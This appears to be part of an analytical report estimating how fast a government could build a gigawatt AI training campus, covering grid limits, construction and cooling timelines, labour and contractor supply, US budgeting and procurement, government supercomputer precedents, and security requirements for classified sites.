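Construction permits in China typically take three to six months. The state owns the grid companies and has steered data centers towards inland provinces with spare power, including Inner Mongolia, where Huawei built its Horinger campus. Power is therefore unlikely to delay a Chinese site, even one that needs 2.4 gigawatts because its chips are less efficient.

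Smaller countries' grids have much less room for a gigawatt site. The table compares a gigawatt with each grid's peak demand in 2024, as listed by Song and colleagues.

| Grid | Peak demand (GW) | One gigawatt as a share |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 7.0 | 14% |
| Ireland and Northern Ireland | 7.1 | 14% |
| Eastern Australia | 33.0 | 3.0% |
| Great Britain | 44.2 | 2.3% |
| Nordic countries | 52.7 | 1.9% |
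| South Korea | 97.1 | 1.0% |
| India | 250 | 0.4% |

The British or South Korean grid could manage a one-gigawatt site, and the main difficulty would be finding a substation with room for it. In Ireland or New Zealand, the site would be the biggest change to the grid in decades. Because it would run day and night, its share of demand would be higher outside the peak hour. On a mild summer night it could be a quarter or more of all demand on the Irish grid, and if it disconnected suddenly, the operator would have seconds to shut down the same amount of generation.

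Some small grids already restrict new connections. Operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Alberta had stopped accepting connection requests when Song and colleagues wrote. Ireland has lifted its pause, but since December 2025 data centers of about 10 megawatts or more have had to provide generation on site or nearby. A gigawatt site there would need its own power station, so the government would still have to queue for turbines.

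## Buildings, cooling and construction crews

Separate crews can put up the buildings while a utility or a gas-plant contractor arranges the power. Three campuses had passed one gigawatt of facility power by November 2026. They took 15 to 29 months from the first land clearing, and the quickest, Colossus 2, started with an existing warehouse.

### The order of work

Stargate Abilene's first building took 16 months, according to Epoch AI's dates. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the chillers were in place and Oracle was delivering the first racks, and the building was fully running in late September. The table places the usual construction steps between those dates, but the months for the earlier steps are typical figures, not records from Abilene.

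| Step | Months after clearing starts | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | 0–4 | Land and permits |
| Foundations and shell | 2–9 | Level ground |
| Electrical rooms | 6–13 | Floor and roof |
| Cooling plant | 7–13 | Concrete pads and pipe trenches |
| Fit-out of the computer halls | 8–14 | Roof and walls |
| Racks and network | 13–16 | Power, clean coolant pipes, a dust-free hall |
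| Commissioning | 11–16 | The equipment under test |

To prepare the site, crews level the ground, lay roads and drains, and bury pipes and cable ducts. They then pour the foundations, raise a steel frame, and add walls and a roof. The roof matters most to the schedule because indoor trades can work in any weather once it is on.

The electrical rooms hold switches, transformers that lower the supply to the voltage the racks use, and batteries that keep the racks running through short interruptions. Factories can assemble and test much of this equipment on steel frames, which crews then bolt into place. Other teams set the cooling machines on pads outside. Electricians and pipefitters hang power bars, cable trays and coolant pipes in the halls. They flush the pipes because grit would block the fine channels on top of the chips.

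Technicians then bring in the racks, connect them and test the network links one by one. Oracle took about three months to install 50,000 GPUs, or about 700 racks, in Abilene's first building. At that pace a single team would need almost two years to install the model site's 4,900 racks, so crews have to fill several buildings at once.

Commissioning is the testing of the whole installation. Engineers check each machine, then run the systems together with electric heaters in place of the servers, and finally cut the power on purpose to test the backup. A building can look finished from outside months before it is ready to run. At Microsoft's campus near Atlanta, one building had its roof and all its mechanical equipment in February 2026 but did not start running until June, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

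Most of these steps overlap, and Meta has overlapped them further. In spring 2025 it began putting GPU clusters in large fabric tents, with prefabricated power and cooling units, while crews were still building the permanent halls. One site went from land clearing to its first structures in eight weeks. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a study by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, found that this method produced the fastest of 138 U.S. projects. SynMax left the tents out of its averages because they carry more operating risk. Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average.

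Permits can delay the start of construction. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit even when they take all their power from the grid. In early 2025, *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (Bye) reported that unclear federal guidance had led some states to regulate data centers much as they do major polluters.

### Opening one building at a time

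Each building on a large campus usually has its own electrical rooms and cooling plant, so the owner can use one building while crews work on the next. New Carlisle opened this way, according to Epoch AI.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 |

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the buildings that were open supplied as much computing as all 18 would have supplied in about ten months. The same calculation for Abilene gives four to five months, because its later buildings opened closer together.

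Opening a site in stages is less useful to a government that wants one very large training run. The first buildings can run smaller jobs, but the largest run cannot start until there are enough chips and the network joining the buildings is ready. The first four buildings at Microsoft's Atlanta campus opened in pairs, which is how the design groups them.

### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves a modern AI rack through two separate loops of liquid. In the first, treated water, often mixed with antifreeze, runs through metal cold plates on the chips and then to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU is a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, where the liquid passes its heat through thin metal plates to the building's water without mixing with it. Separating the loops keeps dirt away from the chips and limits how much liquid can leak onto the servers.

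The flow each rack needs follows from the heat:

flow (litres per second) = heat (kW) ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at 1.9 kilowatts each gives off 137 kilowatts of heat. Liquid carries away roughly 85% of it, which takes about 2.8 litres a second if the liquid warms by 10 °C. Fans remove the rest. Across the model site, air cooling has to remove nearly 200 megawatts from the servers and other computing equipment, so even a liquid-cooled site of this size needs a very large air-cooling system. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers put almost all their heat into the liquid, which reduces that load.

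Outside the building there are three common ways to get rid of the heat.

Cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water, are compact and use little electricity. Seven of them serve one Google building in Omaha, and Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at 210 megawatts, or 30 each. The model site would need about 26 towers of that size, or about 465 air-cooled chillers instead.

Chillers can supply cold water even on a hot day, but an air-cooled chiller then needs about one megawatt of electricity for every three or four megawatts of heat it moves. This accounts for most of the difference between a peak PUE of 1.4 and one close to 1.

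Dry coolers are large radiators with fans. They use almost no water and much less electricity than chillers, but they can only cool the water to a few degrees above air temperature. Nvidia rates its Vera Rubin racks for supply water at 45 °C, so a site built for them could probably cool the racks with dry coolers alone for most of the year in most climates, and use some chillers for the air-cooled equipment. Colossus 2 uses both dry coolers and chillers.

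The choice greatly affects water use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so towers removing 769 megawatts would evaporate around 320 litres a second, or 28 million litres a day at full load. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the water to stop minerals from building up, which might add a quarter. The total is about what 30,000 American households use. By contrast, The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that the closed system at Fairwater Atlanta uses about as much water in a year as 20 households. A government can therefore build in a dry region, but a closed system will need more machines and more electricity.

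### Lead times for cooling and backup equipment

Makers seldom publish delivery times for this equipment. The figures below are rough industry norms for large orders.

| Equipment | Typical lead time (months) |
|---|---|
| Coolant distribution units | 3–6 |
| Cooling towers | 4–6 |
| Dry coolers | 5–9 |
| Air-cooled chillers | 6–12 |
| Diesel generators of 2–3 MW | 18–30 |

A determined buyer can get chillers sooner. xAI had 119 at its Colossus 2 site by 22 August 2025, less than six months after it bought the warehouse, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Owners can also rent mobile chillers until the permanent ones arrive.

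Generators take the longest to get, but a training site may not need many. If the power fails, the site has to keep running only long enough to save its work, and batteries can cover that. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak load. A government that wanted the site to serve military users around the clock would have to buy the full set of generators.

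### How Epoch AI dates a build

Many published construction times come from the builders, who may start the clock late or stop it early. Epoch AI tries to apply the same three milestones to every campus:

- Construction starts when images or permits first show land clearing or building work.
- The site is first operational when there is evidence of a live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power. By default this is 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the equipment is not yet there.
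- It reaches one gigawatt when total facility power first passes that level, even if more buildings are to come.

Free satellite images arrive about every three days, but they are coarse, and clouds can hide the ground. The sharp images that show individual cooling fans come only every few months. A campus may therefore have passed a milestone some time before anyone sees the evidence.

To turn images into megawatts, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling machine, counts the machines and measures their fans. It then applies a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

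IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Depending on its fan speed, a machine could cool half or twice as much as the model predicts, but where Epoch AI had reference figures, its estimates have come out between 77% and 118% of them. Misidentifying the type of machine can still make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's first calculation for a building at Fairwater Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size, because the analysts mistook dry condensers for cooling towers.

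The 150-day rule is probably a little short for large buildings. The first building at Google's Omaha campus started running about six months after its roof was complete, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the fourth building at Abilene took about eight months. Some of the dates are also circular evidence, because Epoch AI infers that a building is running partly from how much time has passed.

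### What the first gigawatt sites took

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that campuses would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. None of the campuses it listed had reached a gigawatt by then, so the whole range was based on forecasts. The low end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

A year later, some measured times are available. The table gives times from land clearing and uses each site's peak PUE to convert IT power to facility power.

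| Campus | Clearing began | First buildings running | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 15 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months |
| Amazon Madison, Mississippi | October 2023 | 21 months | Smaller site |
| Google Omaha | November 2021 | 28 months | Smaller site |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 months | Not reached |
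| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | 58 months (forecast) |

The Madison dates come from Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*. The measured range is 1.3 to 2.4 years, and both campuses with entirely new buildings took more than two years. All three gigawatt sites were later than Epoch AI had forecast, New Carlisle by two months and Colossus 2 and Abilene by four months each. Epoch AI had also expected Fairwater Atlanta to be near a gigawatt by March 2026 and Meta's Prometheus to pass a gigawatt in May, but it estimates that both are still below a gigawatt.

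Fairwater Wisconsin is likely to exceed the old upper limit. Epoch AI expects the last nine of the campus's eleven buildings to open in May 2028, almost five years after clearing began. Much of that time went to decisions rather than construction, because Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and later changed the design. A government that revises its plans after breaking ground could easily lose time in the same way.

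The measured build time also depends on the starting date. Amazon says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024, and DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported seven buildings running within seven months. The satellite images show land being cleared in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that those seven buildings were running in June 2025, 16 months later. Counted from September 2024, the campus reached a gigawatt in 18 months.

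Construction seems to be speeding up. The campuses in the table that broke ground in 2024 or 2025 opened their first buildings in 8 to 16 months, while the older ones took 21 to 33. SynMax found that American projects due in 2025 finished about five months faster than earlier ones, and that large projects were no slower than small ones. Both comparisons favor the recent builders. Slow projects that started in 2025 have not opened yet, so they are missing from the table. SynMax's projects averaged only 65 megawatts, so they are weak evidence about a gigawatt site.

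A government that hires experienced contractors and builds new halls should probably allow 24 to 30 months from land clearing to a gigawatt, and 16 to 20 months to get the first building running. These estimates assume that equipment and power arrive on time, which did not always happen at Abilene.

### Colossus 1 and its 122 days

The most quoted figure for construction speed comes from Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it finished the site in 122 days after others quoted 24 months. The satellite record broadly supports the 122-day figure. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on the site began on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September, 131 days later. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, puts the time from the first rack's arrival to the start of training at 19 days.

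xAI skipped much of the work a new gigawatt site needs because it moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory, which already had a roof, a floor and road access. The first stage had about 139 megawatts of IT power, less than a fifth of the model site's 769 megawatts.

xAI also opened with equipment that it later replaced. By February 2026 crews had disconnected or removed all the original air-cooled chillers, leaving cooling towers to do the job. The second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, and the third came into use that autumn. During the changeover, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power fell from 340 to 268 megawatts for a few months. Work on the site therefore went on for more than a year after the celebrated opening.

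xAI says it doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Added to the 122 days for the first stage, that makes 214, but the company's own timeline puts the larger cluster 276 days after groundbreaking. The 92 days presumably leave out a gap between the stages.

At full speed, Colossus 1 added about one megawatt of IT power a day. At that rate, a 769-megawatt site would take about two years. To finish sooner, a builder has to run several such projects at once, with several times the workers and equipment.

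Governments own empty factories and depots, and reusing a suitable one could save perhaps six to nine months of site preparation and shell construction. But few buildings come with enough power. A planned Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, uses a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, but Epoch AI expects the site to provide no more than 0.3 gigawatts.

### Colossus 2, announced and observed

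xAI tried the same approach on a larger scale at Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse of about 93,000 square metres in March 2025 and took its early power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. The announcements ran well ahead of the building.

| Date | Announcement or forecast | Capacity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A gigawatt possible three months after the first 200 MW | Cooling for about 200 MW |
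| November 2025 | A gigawatt in February 2026 | 239 MW of IT power |
| January 2026 | Musk announces the first gigawatt training cluster | 239 MW of IT power, 350 MW of cooling |
| June 2026 | | 946 MW of IT power |

The September forecast appeared in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The jump from 200 megawatts took about ten months instead of three.

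Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* repeated the January announcement as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's reply that the site had far too little cooling to run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. At about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, 350 megawatts of cooling would support roughly 160,000 of them. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, and evidence that it had done so came in June.

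SpaceX was more careful in its later share prospectus, the amended *S-1/A*, which defines "gigawatt-scale" as infrastructure designed for about a gigawatt or more. A site can therefore qualify before it draws that much power. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports the company's figures of about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power for Colossus 1 and 2 combined, and 91 days to bring the first Colossus 2 cluster online. Epoch AI counts almost eight months from land clearing to that cluster, so SpaceX must have started counting later or stopped earlier.

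Colossus 2 still has the best observed record of any gigawatt site. It added IT power at about two megawatts a day on average, and nearly doubled it in ten weeks in spring 2026. The company had a ready-made building, its own supply of chips and an owner willing to pay for temporary equipment. A ministry would find the spending on temporary equipment hardest to copy, because auditors would question why it had bought both temporary and permanent cooling plant.

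### How many workers a site needs

Large campuses employ thousands of construction workers at once. More than 6,000 people a day were working at Abilene in 2025, and about 4,000 at New Carlisle. Meta expected 5,000 at the peak of construction at Hyperion, and Microsoft expected about 3,000 for the first part of Fairwater Wisconsin.

An estimate based on costs gives a similar result. The model site costs about $9 billion, excluding servers and network. If 30% of that pays for on-site labour at $100 an hour, including overheads, construction takes 27 million hours. At 2,400 hours a year per person, this is about 11,000 worker-years, or an average of 5,000 people over 27 months. The peak would be higher, perhaps 6,000 to 8,000.

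Electricians are usually the scarcest trade, because a data center is mostly a system for distributing electricity. Pipefitters and welders who can build clean coolant loops are also hard to find, as are commissioning engineers and the technicians who program the control systems. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years in the United States, longer than the whole build, so a government has to recruit people who are already qualified.

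If electricians make up a third to a half of a crew of 6,000, the site needs 2,000 to 3,000 of them at the peak, and the table uses 2,500. Countries count electricians differently, so the shares are approximate.

| Country | Electricians | Share needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 800,000 | 0.3% |
| Britain | 200,000 | 1.3% |
| Australia | 190,000 | 1.3% |
| Canada | 105,000 | 2.4% |
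| A country of five million with Britain's ratio | 15,000 | 17% |

These shares understate the difficulty, since many electricians wire houses or maintain existing buildings and have never worked on industrial switchgear. The work is also all in one place. The Abilene area has about 180,000 people, so at the national average it would have a little over 400 electricians. Nearly all the other electricians had to come from elsewhere, and a remote site also has to house them.

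### How many contractors could run the job

A general contractor plans the work, then hires and coordinates the specialist firms. In the United States, perhaps ten to fifteen general contractors have built data centers large enough to lead a project of 100 megawatts or more, including Turner, DPR, Holder, Mortenson and HITT. Far fewer have led work on a gigawatt campus, and they tend to share the job. Amazon used four general contractors at New Carlisle, and Meta hired Turner, DPR and Mortenson together for Hyperion. The specialist firms include big electrical contractors, such as Rosendin and Cupertino Electric, and mechanical contractors of similar size.

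Almost all of these companies are busy. The United States added about 11 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025. For 2026, developers announced nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts, but SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling 10 gigawatts, to open. One more gigawatt is about a tenth of a year's work for the industry. If electricians do 40% of the work, building ten gigawatts a year would occupy about 45,000 of them, or one in eighteen electricians in the country. A government could outbid a private developer for a good crew, but this would delay the developer's site.

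Europe has capable builders, including the Irish firms Mercury, Kirby and Winthrop, which work across the continent, but none has finished a gigawatt campus. Army engineers or a public works department could do some of the earthmoving and concrete work, for which crews are easier to find. A small state would probably need a foreign general contractor, and most of its electricians would come from abroad on temporary visas.

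## Budgets, contracts and security rules: the pace of government computing projects

Experienced contractors can take a gigawatt campus from land clearing to full power in about 24 to 30 months. Before land clearing can start, a US government agency needs money from Congress, approvals from its own department, bids from suppliers and an environmental review. The country's three largest public supercomputers each use only a few percent of a gigawatt, yet they took between five and eleven years from tender to full operation.

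### Getting the money

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October. Agencies start planning their budgets about 18 months earlier, and the president normally sends Congress the combined request in the February before the year starts. A government that decided in December 2026 to build a site could still make a late addition to the request for the year beginning in October 2027.

Congress last passed all its spending bills on time in 1996. When the bills are late, it usually passes a stopgap law that holds agencies at the previous year's spending and forbids most new projects. The money would therefore probably arrive between October 2027 and spring 2028, or 10 to 16 months after the decision. Missing the February request would add a year. The agency could not sign contracts before the money arrived, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided.

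The $29 billion model site would also cost far more than anything in the current budget for public computing. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for Frontier and Aurora, gets a little over $8 billion a year for all its work, so the site would use up more than three years of its budget.

The Department of Energy's main AI program, the Genesis Mission, is much smaller too. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reported in July that the White House had promised more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found that the department had relabelled $320 million as Genesis funding in December 2025, and that some of this money predated the program. Even at this scale, the program has caused arguments over money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that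 Darío Gil, who leads the program, has had to deny reports that the department's science office is diverting research funds to it.

### The Energy Department's five approvals

The Energy Department runs the largest government computers and owns many of the likely sites, so its rules would probably apply. Its Order 413.3B divides every large construction project into stages, and a senior official has to approve each stage. The times below are rough norms for large projects.

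| Critical decision | What the department approves | Time after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for the project | 3–6 months |
| CD-1 | The general approach and a rough cost range | 6–18 months |
| CD-2 | A fixed scope, budget and schedule | 12–24 months |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | 0–6 months |
| CD-4 | The finished project, ready to operate | The length of construction |

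The Exascale Computing Project was a research program that prepared software and chip technology for the newest supercomputers. The department approved the need for it in July 2016, the approach in January 2017, and the budget and the start of the main work together in February 2020, 43 months after the first decision.

The order lets officials combine stages and approve some purchases early. Early approval would matter a great deal for a gigawatt site because transformers take three to four years to arrive, and an agency that waited for the full design before ordering them would lose most of that time.

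The department has reasons for caution. In 2007 it began building a plant in South Carolina to turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, before the design was complete. The estimated cost rose from $4.8 billion to about $17 billion, and the government cancelled the plant in 2018. The same order covers data centers, though a data center should need less review than a plutonium plant because it is a much more familiar kind of building.

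### Tenders, protests and environmental review

The national laboratory that will house a large computer writes a specification, invites bids, scores them and negotiates a contract. The time from the invitation to the announcement of a winner was 13 months for Frontier, 16 for El Capitan and 15 for Discovery, Frontier's successor. The laboratories start talking to suppliers long before they invite bids. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has asked companies about technology that might be available in 2029 or 2030 for a future computing center.

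Smaller purchases can go much faster. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inference System* (2025), a notice for a machine that runs trained models, gave suppliers one week to respond. A $20 billion purchase would attract far more scrutiny.

A losing bidder can protest, usually to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has to decide within 100 days. The agency normally suspends the contract in the meantime. Lawsuits take longer. The Defense Department invited bids for a $10 billion cloud computing contract in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and the department cancelled the contract in 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after the first invitation.

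The GAO generally does not hear protests over purchases by the contractors that run the national laboratories. A laboratory could therefore buy the computers with less risk of delay than the Defense Department could.

Federal agencies also have to study the environmental effects of a major project before they start building. The White House's environmental council found that full environmental impact statements averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Since 2023 the law has set limits of two years for a full statement and one year for a shorter assessment, though agencies can extend them.

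A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to look for ways to exempt large data centers from this review. It also presumes that no review is necessary when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. That presumption helps private developers, but a site the government owned and paid for would probably not qualify.

Many of these steps can overlap:

| Step | Typical time | What can happen at the same time |
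|---|---|---|
| Budget request and appropriation | 10–16 months | Everything except signing large contracts |
| CD-0 and CD-1 | 9–24 months | Budget request, environmental review |
| Tender | 10–16 months | Budget request, environmental review, design |
| Protest | 0–3 months, longer in court | Environmental review, design |
| Environmental review | 1–2 years | Everything except construction |
| CD-2 and CD-3 | 12–30 months | Tender, environmental review |

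Done one after another, these steps would take four to nine years. A department with strong political support could probably break ground 18 to 24 months after the decision if it started the tender and the environmental review before the money arrived. Its usual pace would be closer to three to four years. Emergency powers could shorten or remove several of the steps.

### Three supercomputers and a spy agency's data center

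Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan are the first American exascale computers, meaning they can do more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. The Utah Data Center belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The table gives the power the three computers drew during a speed test, excluding cooling, and the approximate electricity supply of the Utah Data Center.

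| Project | Tender | Contract | Full operation | Power (MW) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | January 2014 | April 2015, revised 2019 | January 2025 | 39 | $500 million |
| Frontier | April 2018 | May 2019 | April 2023 | 25 | $600 million |
| El Capitan | April 2018 | August 2019 | January 2025 | 30 | $600 million |
| Utah Data Center | 2010 | September 2010 | About May 2014 | 65 | $1.5 billion, without computers |

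Aurora took longest, mainly because of its supplier. In 2015 Intel agreed to deliver a much smaller machine in 2018, but it then cancelled the chip the machine was designed around. The Energy Department and Intel agreed on a new exascale machine for 2021, but the replacement chip was also late. Crews installed the last parts in June 2023, and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois opened the machine to researchers in January 2025.

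Frontier went much better. Technicians assembled it at Oak Ridge in the second half of 2021, and it passed the exascale mark in May 2022, but it needed almost another year of repairs and testing before it opened fully. In late 2022 the project's director said that a whole day without a hardware failure would be outstanding. Oak Ridge had plenty of practice by then. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), it has deployed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was the fastest in the world in its time.

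All three contracts were for chips that did not yet exist, so the laboratories spent part of the time waiting for AMD and Intel to develop them. A government that bought Nvidia's current products would avoid that wait, but it would still have to do the work on power. Livermore spent about two years and $100 million raising its computing center's supply from 45 to 85 megawatts for El Capitan. The utility ComEd finished a new 138-kilovolt substation at Argonne for Aurora in January 2023, its third for the laboratory.

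The Utah site is a better comparison for the buildings, since the NSA started with empty land. Congress provided the first money in 2009, and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed construction, broke ground in January 2011. The site was supposed to open in the autumn of 2013. That October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ten electrical failures in 13 months had destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of machinery. These were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors and makes a flash hot enough to melt metal. The contractors and the Corps disagreed about the cause. The Corps' investigators concluded that the rush to build had bypassed the usual quality controls.

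Utah opened about eight months late, roughly 40 months after groundbreaking. Stargate Abilene, with almost twenty times the power, took 29 months from land clearing. Utah's lead contractors included DPR, which also builds for Meta, so the slower schedule was probably due more to the government's own requirements and the electrical faults than to a lack of skilled builders.

All of these projects are far smaller than a gigawatt. The three supercomputers together draw about 93 megawatts, or 12% of the 769 megawatts of IT power at the model site. Their contracts total $1.7 billion, compared with $20 billion for the model site's servers and network. The Utah site has about a fifteenth of a gigawatt of power. A gigawatt site would therefore be far outside a federal agency's experience, although its contractors might have built one before.

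### Sharing a computer with the company that makes it

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a faster way to get computers. Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) describes an agreement with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. A day later, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) announced two more at Argonne. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and arrive in 2026, and Solstice would have 100,000.

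Solstice would be the largest by far. Its 100,000 GPUs would provide about 250,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the model site's capacity. 3DTested's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. Gov't* (2025) gives its power as 200 megawatts, about what the computing hardware alone would draw. With cooling, the site would probably need about 280 megawatts.

The department describes the arrangement as shared investment and shared computing power. 3DTested's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* quotes an official who told Reuters that the department hosts the AMD machines, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides use the machines. The article suggests that taxpayers may end up paying the companies' operating costs.

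It is still unclear who owns Lux. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility says that AMD is co-investing with the department. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy computing time on the machine from Oak Ridge, which would make more sense if Oak Ridge owned it. Oracle was part of the original plan, but the laboratory stopped mentioning Oracle in its descriptions of Lux in early 2026.

| System | Laboratory | Who pays | Likely owner | Status in December 2026 |
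|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD and the Energy Department | Unclear | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Energy Department | Government | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle | Unclear | Due in 2026, apparently not yet running |
| Solstice | Argonne | Mostly private investors | Probably private | Planning |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Energy Department | Government | Due in 2027 and 2028 |

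Lux is the best test of the new approach so far. AMD (2025) promised it for early 2026. The company later expected it to start work on funded projects in October, and it went live in November, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). Even with the delay, Lux took 13 months from announcement to operation. Discovery, which the Department of Energy announced on the same day as Lux after an ordinary competitive tender, should arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029.

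The comparison makes the partnership look better than it should. Lux uses AMD's MI355X, which was already on sale, while Discovery is waiting for a chip that AMD was still developing. Lux is also much smaller than a frontier training cluster. It entered the November 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

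Equinox is behind schedule. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* estimated delivery in the first half of 2026. Amir calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was presumably not open by late November. An undated page, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, describes both Argonne machines as in the planning stages.

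Solstice is further from completion. Soon after the announcement, Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for the machine or where it would stand. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they would build, run and finance a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its land. The center would have 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The center is probably Solstice under a new name, or a project that has absorbed it.

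Argonne wants private investors to put in at least $6 billion during the first 18 months of construction and deployment (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). At Epoch AI's prices, $6 billion would buy the servers and network for about 100,000 GPUs, but the whole site would cost over $8 billion. Replies to its request were due on 21 August. If Argonne chose its partners in early 2027 and kept to the 18 months, the first phase would open in the second half of 2028, almost three years after the department announced Solstice.

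The Department of Energy had already asked the public in 2024 how to build AI computing at the scale of the leading companies (Lockwood, 2024, *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*). In 2026 Argonne, one of its national laboratories, was still asking how to pay for it.

These partnerships are quick when a company already has the chips and is willing to pay for them. In exchange, the company gets a share of the computing and possibly the machine itself. Solstice would be closer to level 2 than level 3, because a private investor would own most of the equipment on government land. This arrangement would not give the government sole control, and a government that paid for everything itself would need the appropriation and tender that the partnership avoids.

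A government can still get a computer running fairly quickly if a building is available. In July 2024 the National Science Foundation awarded $457 million for a computing facility at the University of Texas, and its main machine, Horizon, opened to early users 28 months later, in November 2026 (Yarbrough 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The award followed several years of planning, and the machine sits in a private company's data center.

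### Mission and Vision

The two Los Alamos computers follow the older approach, in which the government buys the machines outright. Mission will run classified simulations for Los Alamos's nuclear weapons design work, and Vision is for AI and open research. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, said it expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build both machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

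The department first announced the pair in October 2025, so they should be fully deployed one and a half to three years after the announcement. Los Alamos will get its complete systems some months to two years after the cloud companies got their first Vera Rubin racks, although its engineers worked with Nvidia on the design and were due to receive a test server in the summer of 2026.

### What classification adds

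If a government wants to train models on secret data or protect the trained model from foreign spies, the computer halls would probably have to follow the rules for classified work.

The strictest American rules apply to rooms where people handle intelligence from sensitive sources. Each room needs solid walls, alarms, controlled doors and protection against eavesdropping, sometimes including metal shielding that blocks the faint radio signals computers give off. An accrediting official approves the security plan before construction starts, then inspects the finished room before anyone can use it. At a training campus, the computer halls and control rooms would need to meet these rules, but the chillers and generators outside could probably follow ordinary ones.

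Inside the United States, American companies generally have to build these rooms, with crews of citizens or permanent residents. Some jobs also require security clearances. In late 2024, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average and a secret clearance about four and a half. Few of the roughly 2,500 electricians on site at the peak would already have a clearance. An agency could start the paperwork during the tender, but only if it knew which contractor would win.

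The American embassy project in Moscow shows why governments impose security rules on construction. Soviet workers began building the embassy in 1979 and hid listening devices in the structure. The United States stopped the work in 1985, then paid about $240 million to replace the top floors using American labour and materials. The building opened in 2000.

Trade rules generally stop federal agencies from buying finished goods made in China on large contracts, and security officials would want to inspect many other parts. Private data centers often use Chinese batteries and electrical components. A classified site that used approved equipment instead might have to wait longer for delivery.

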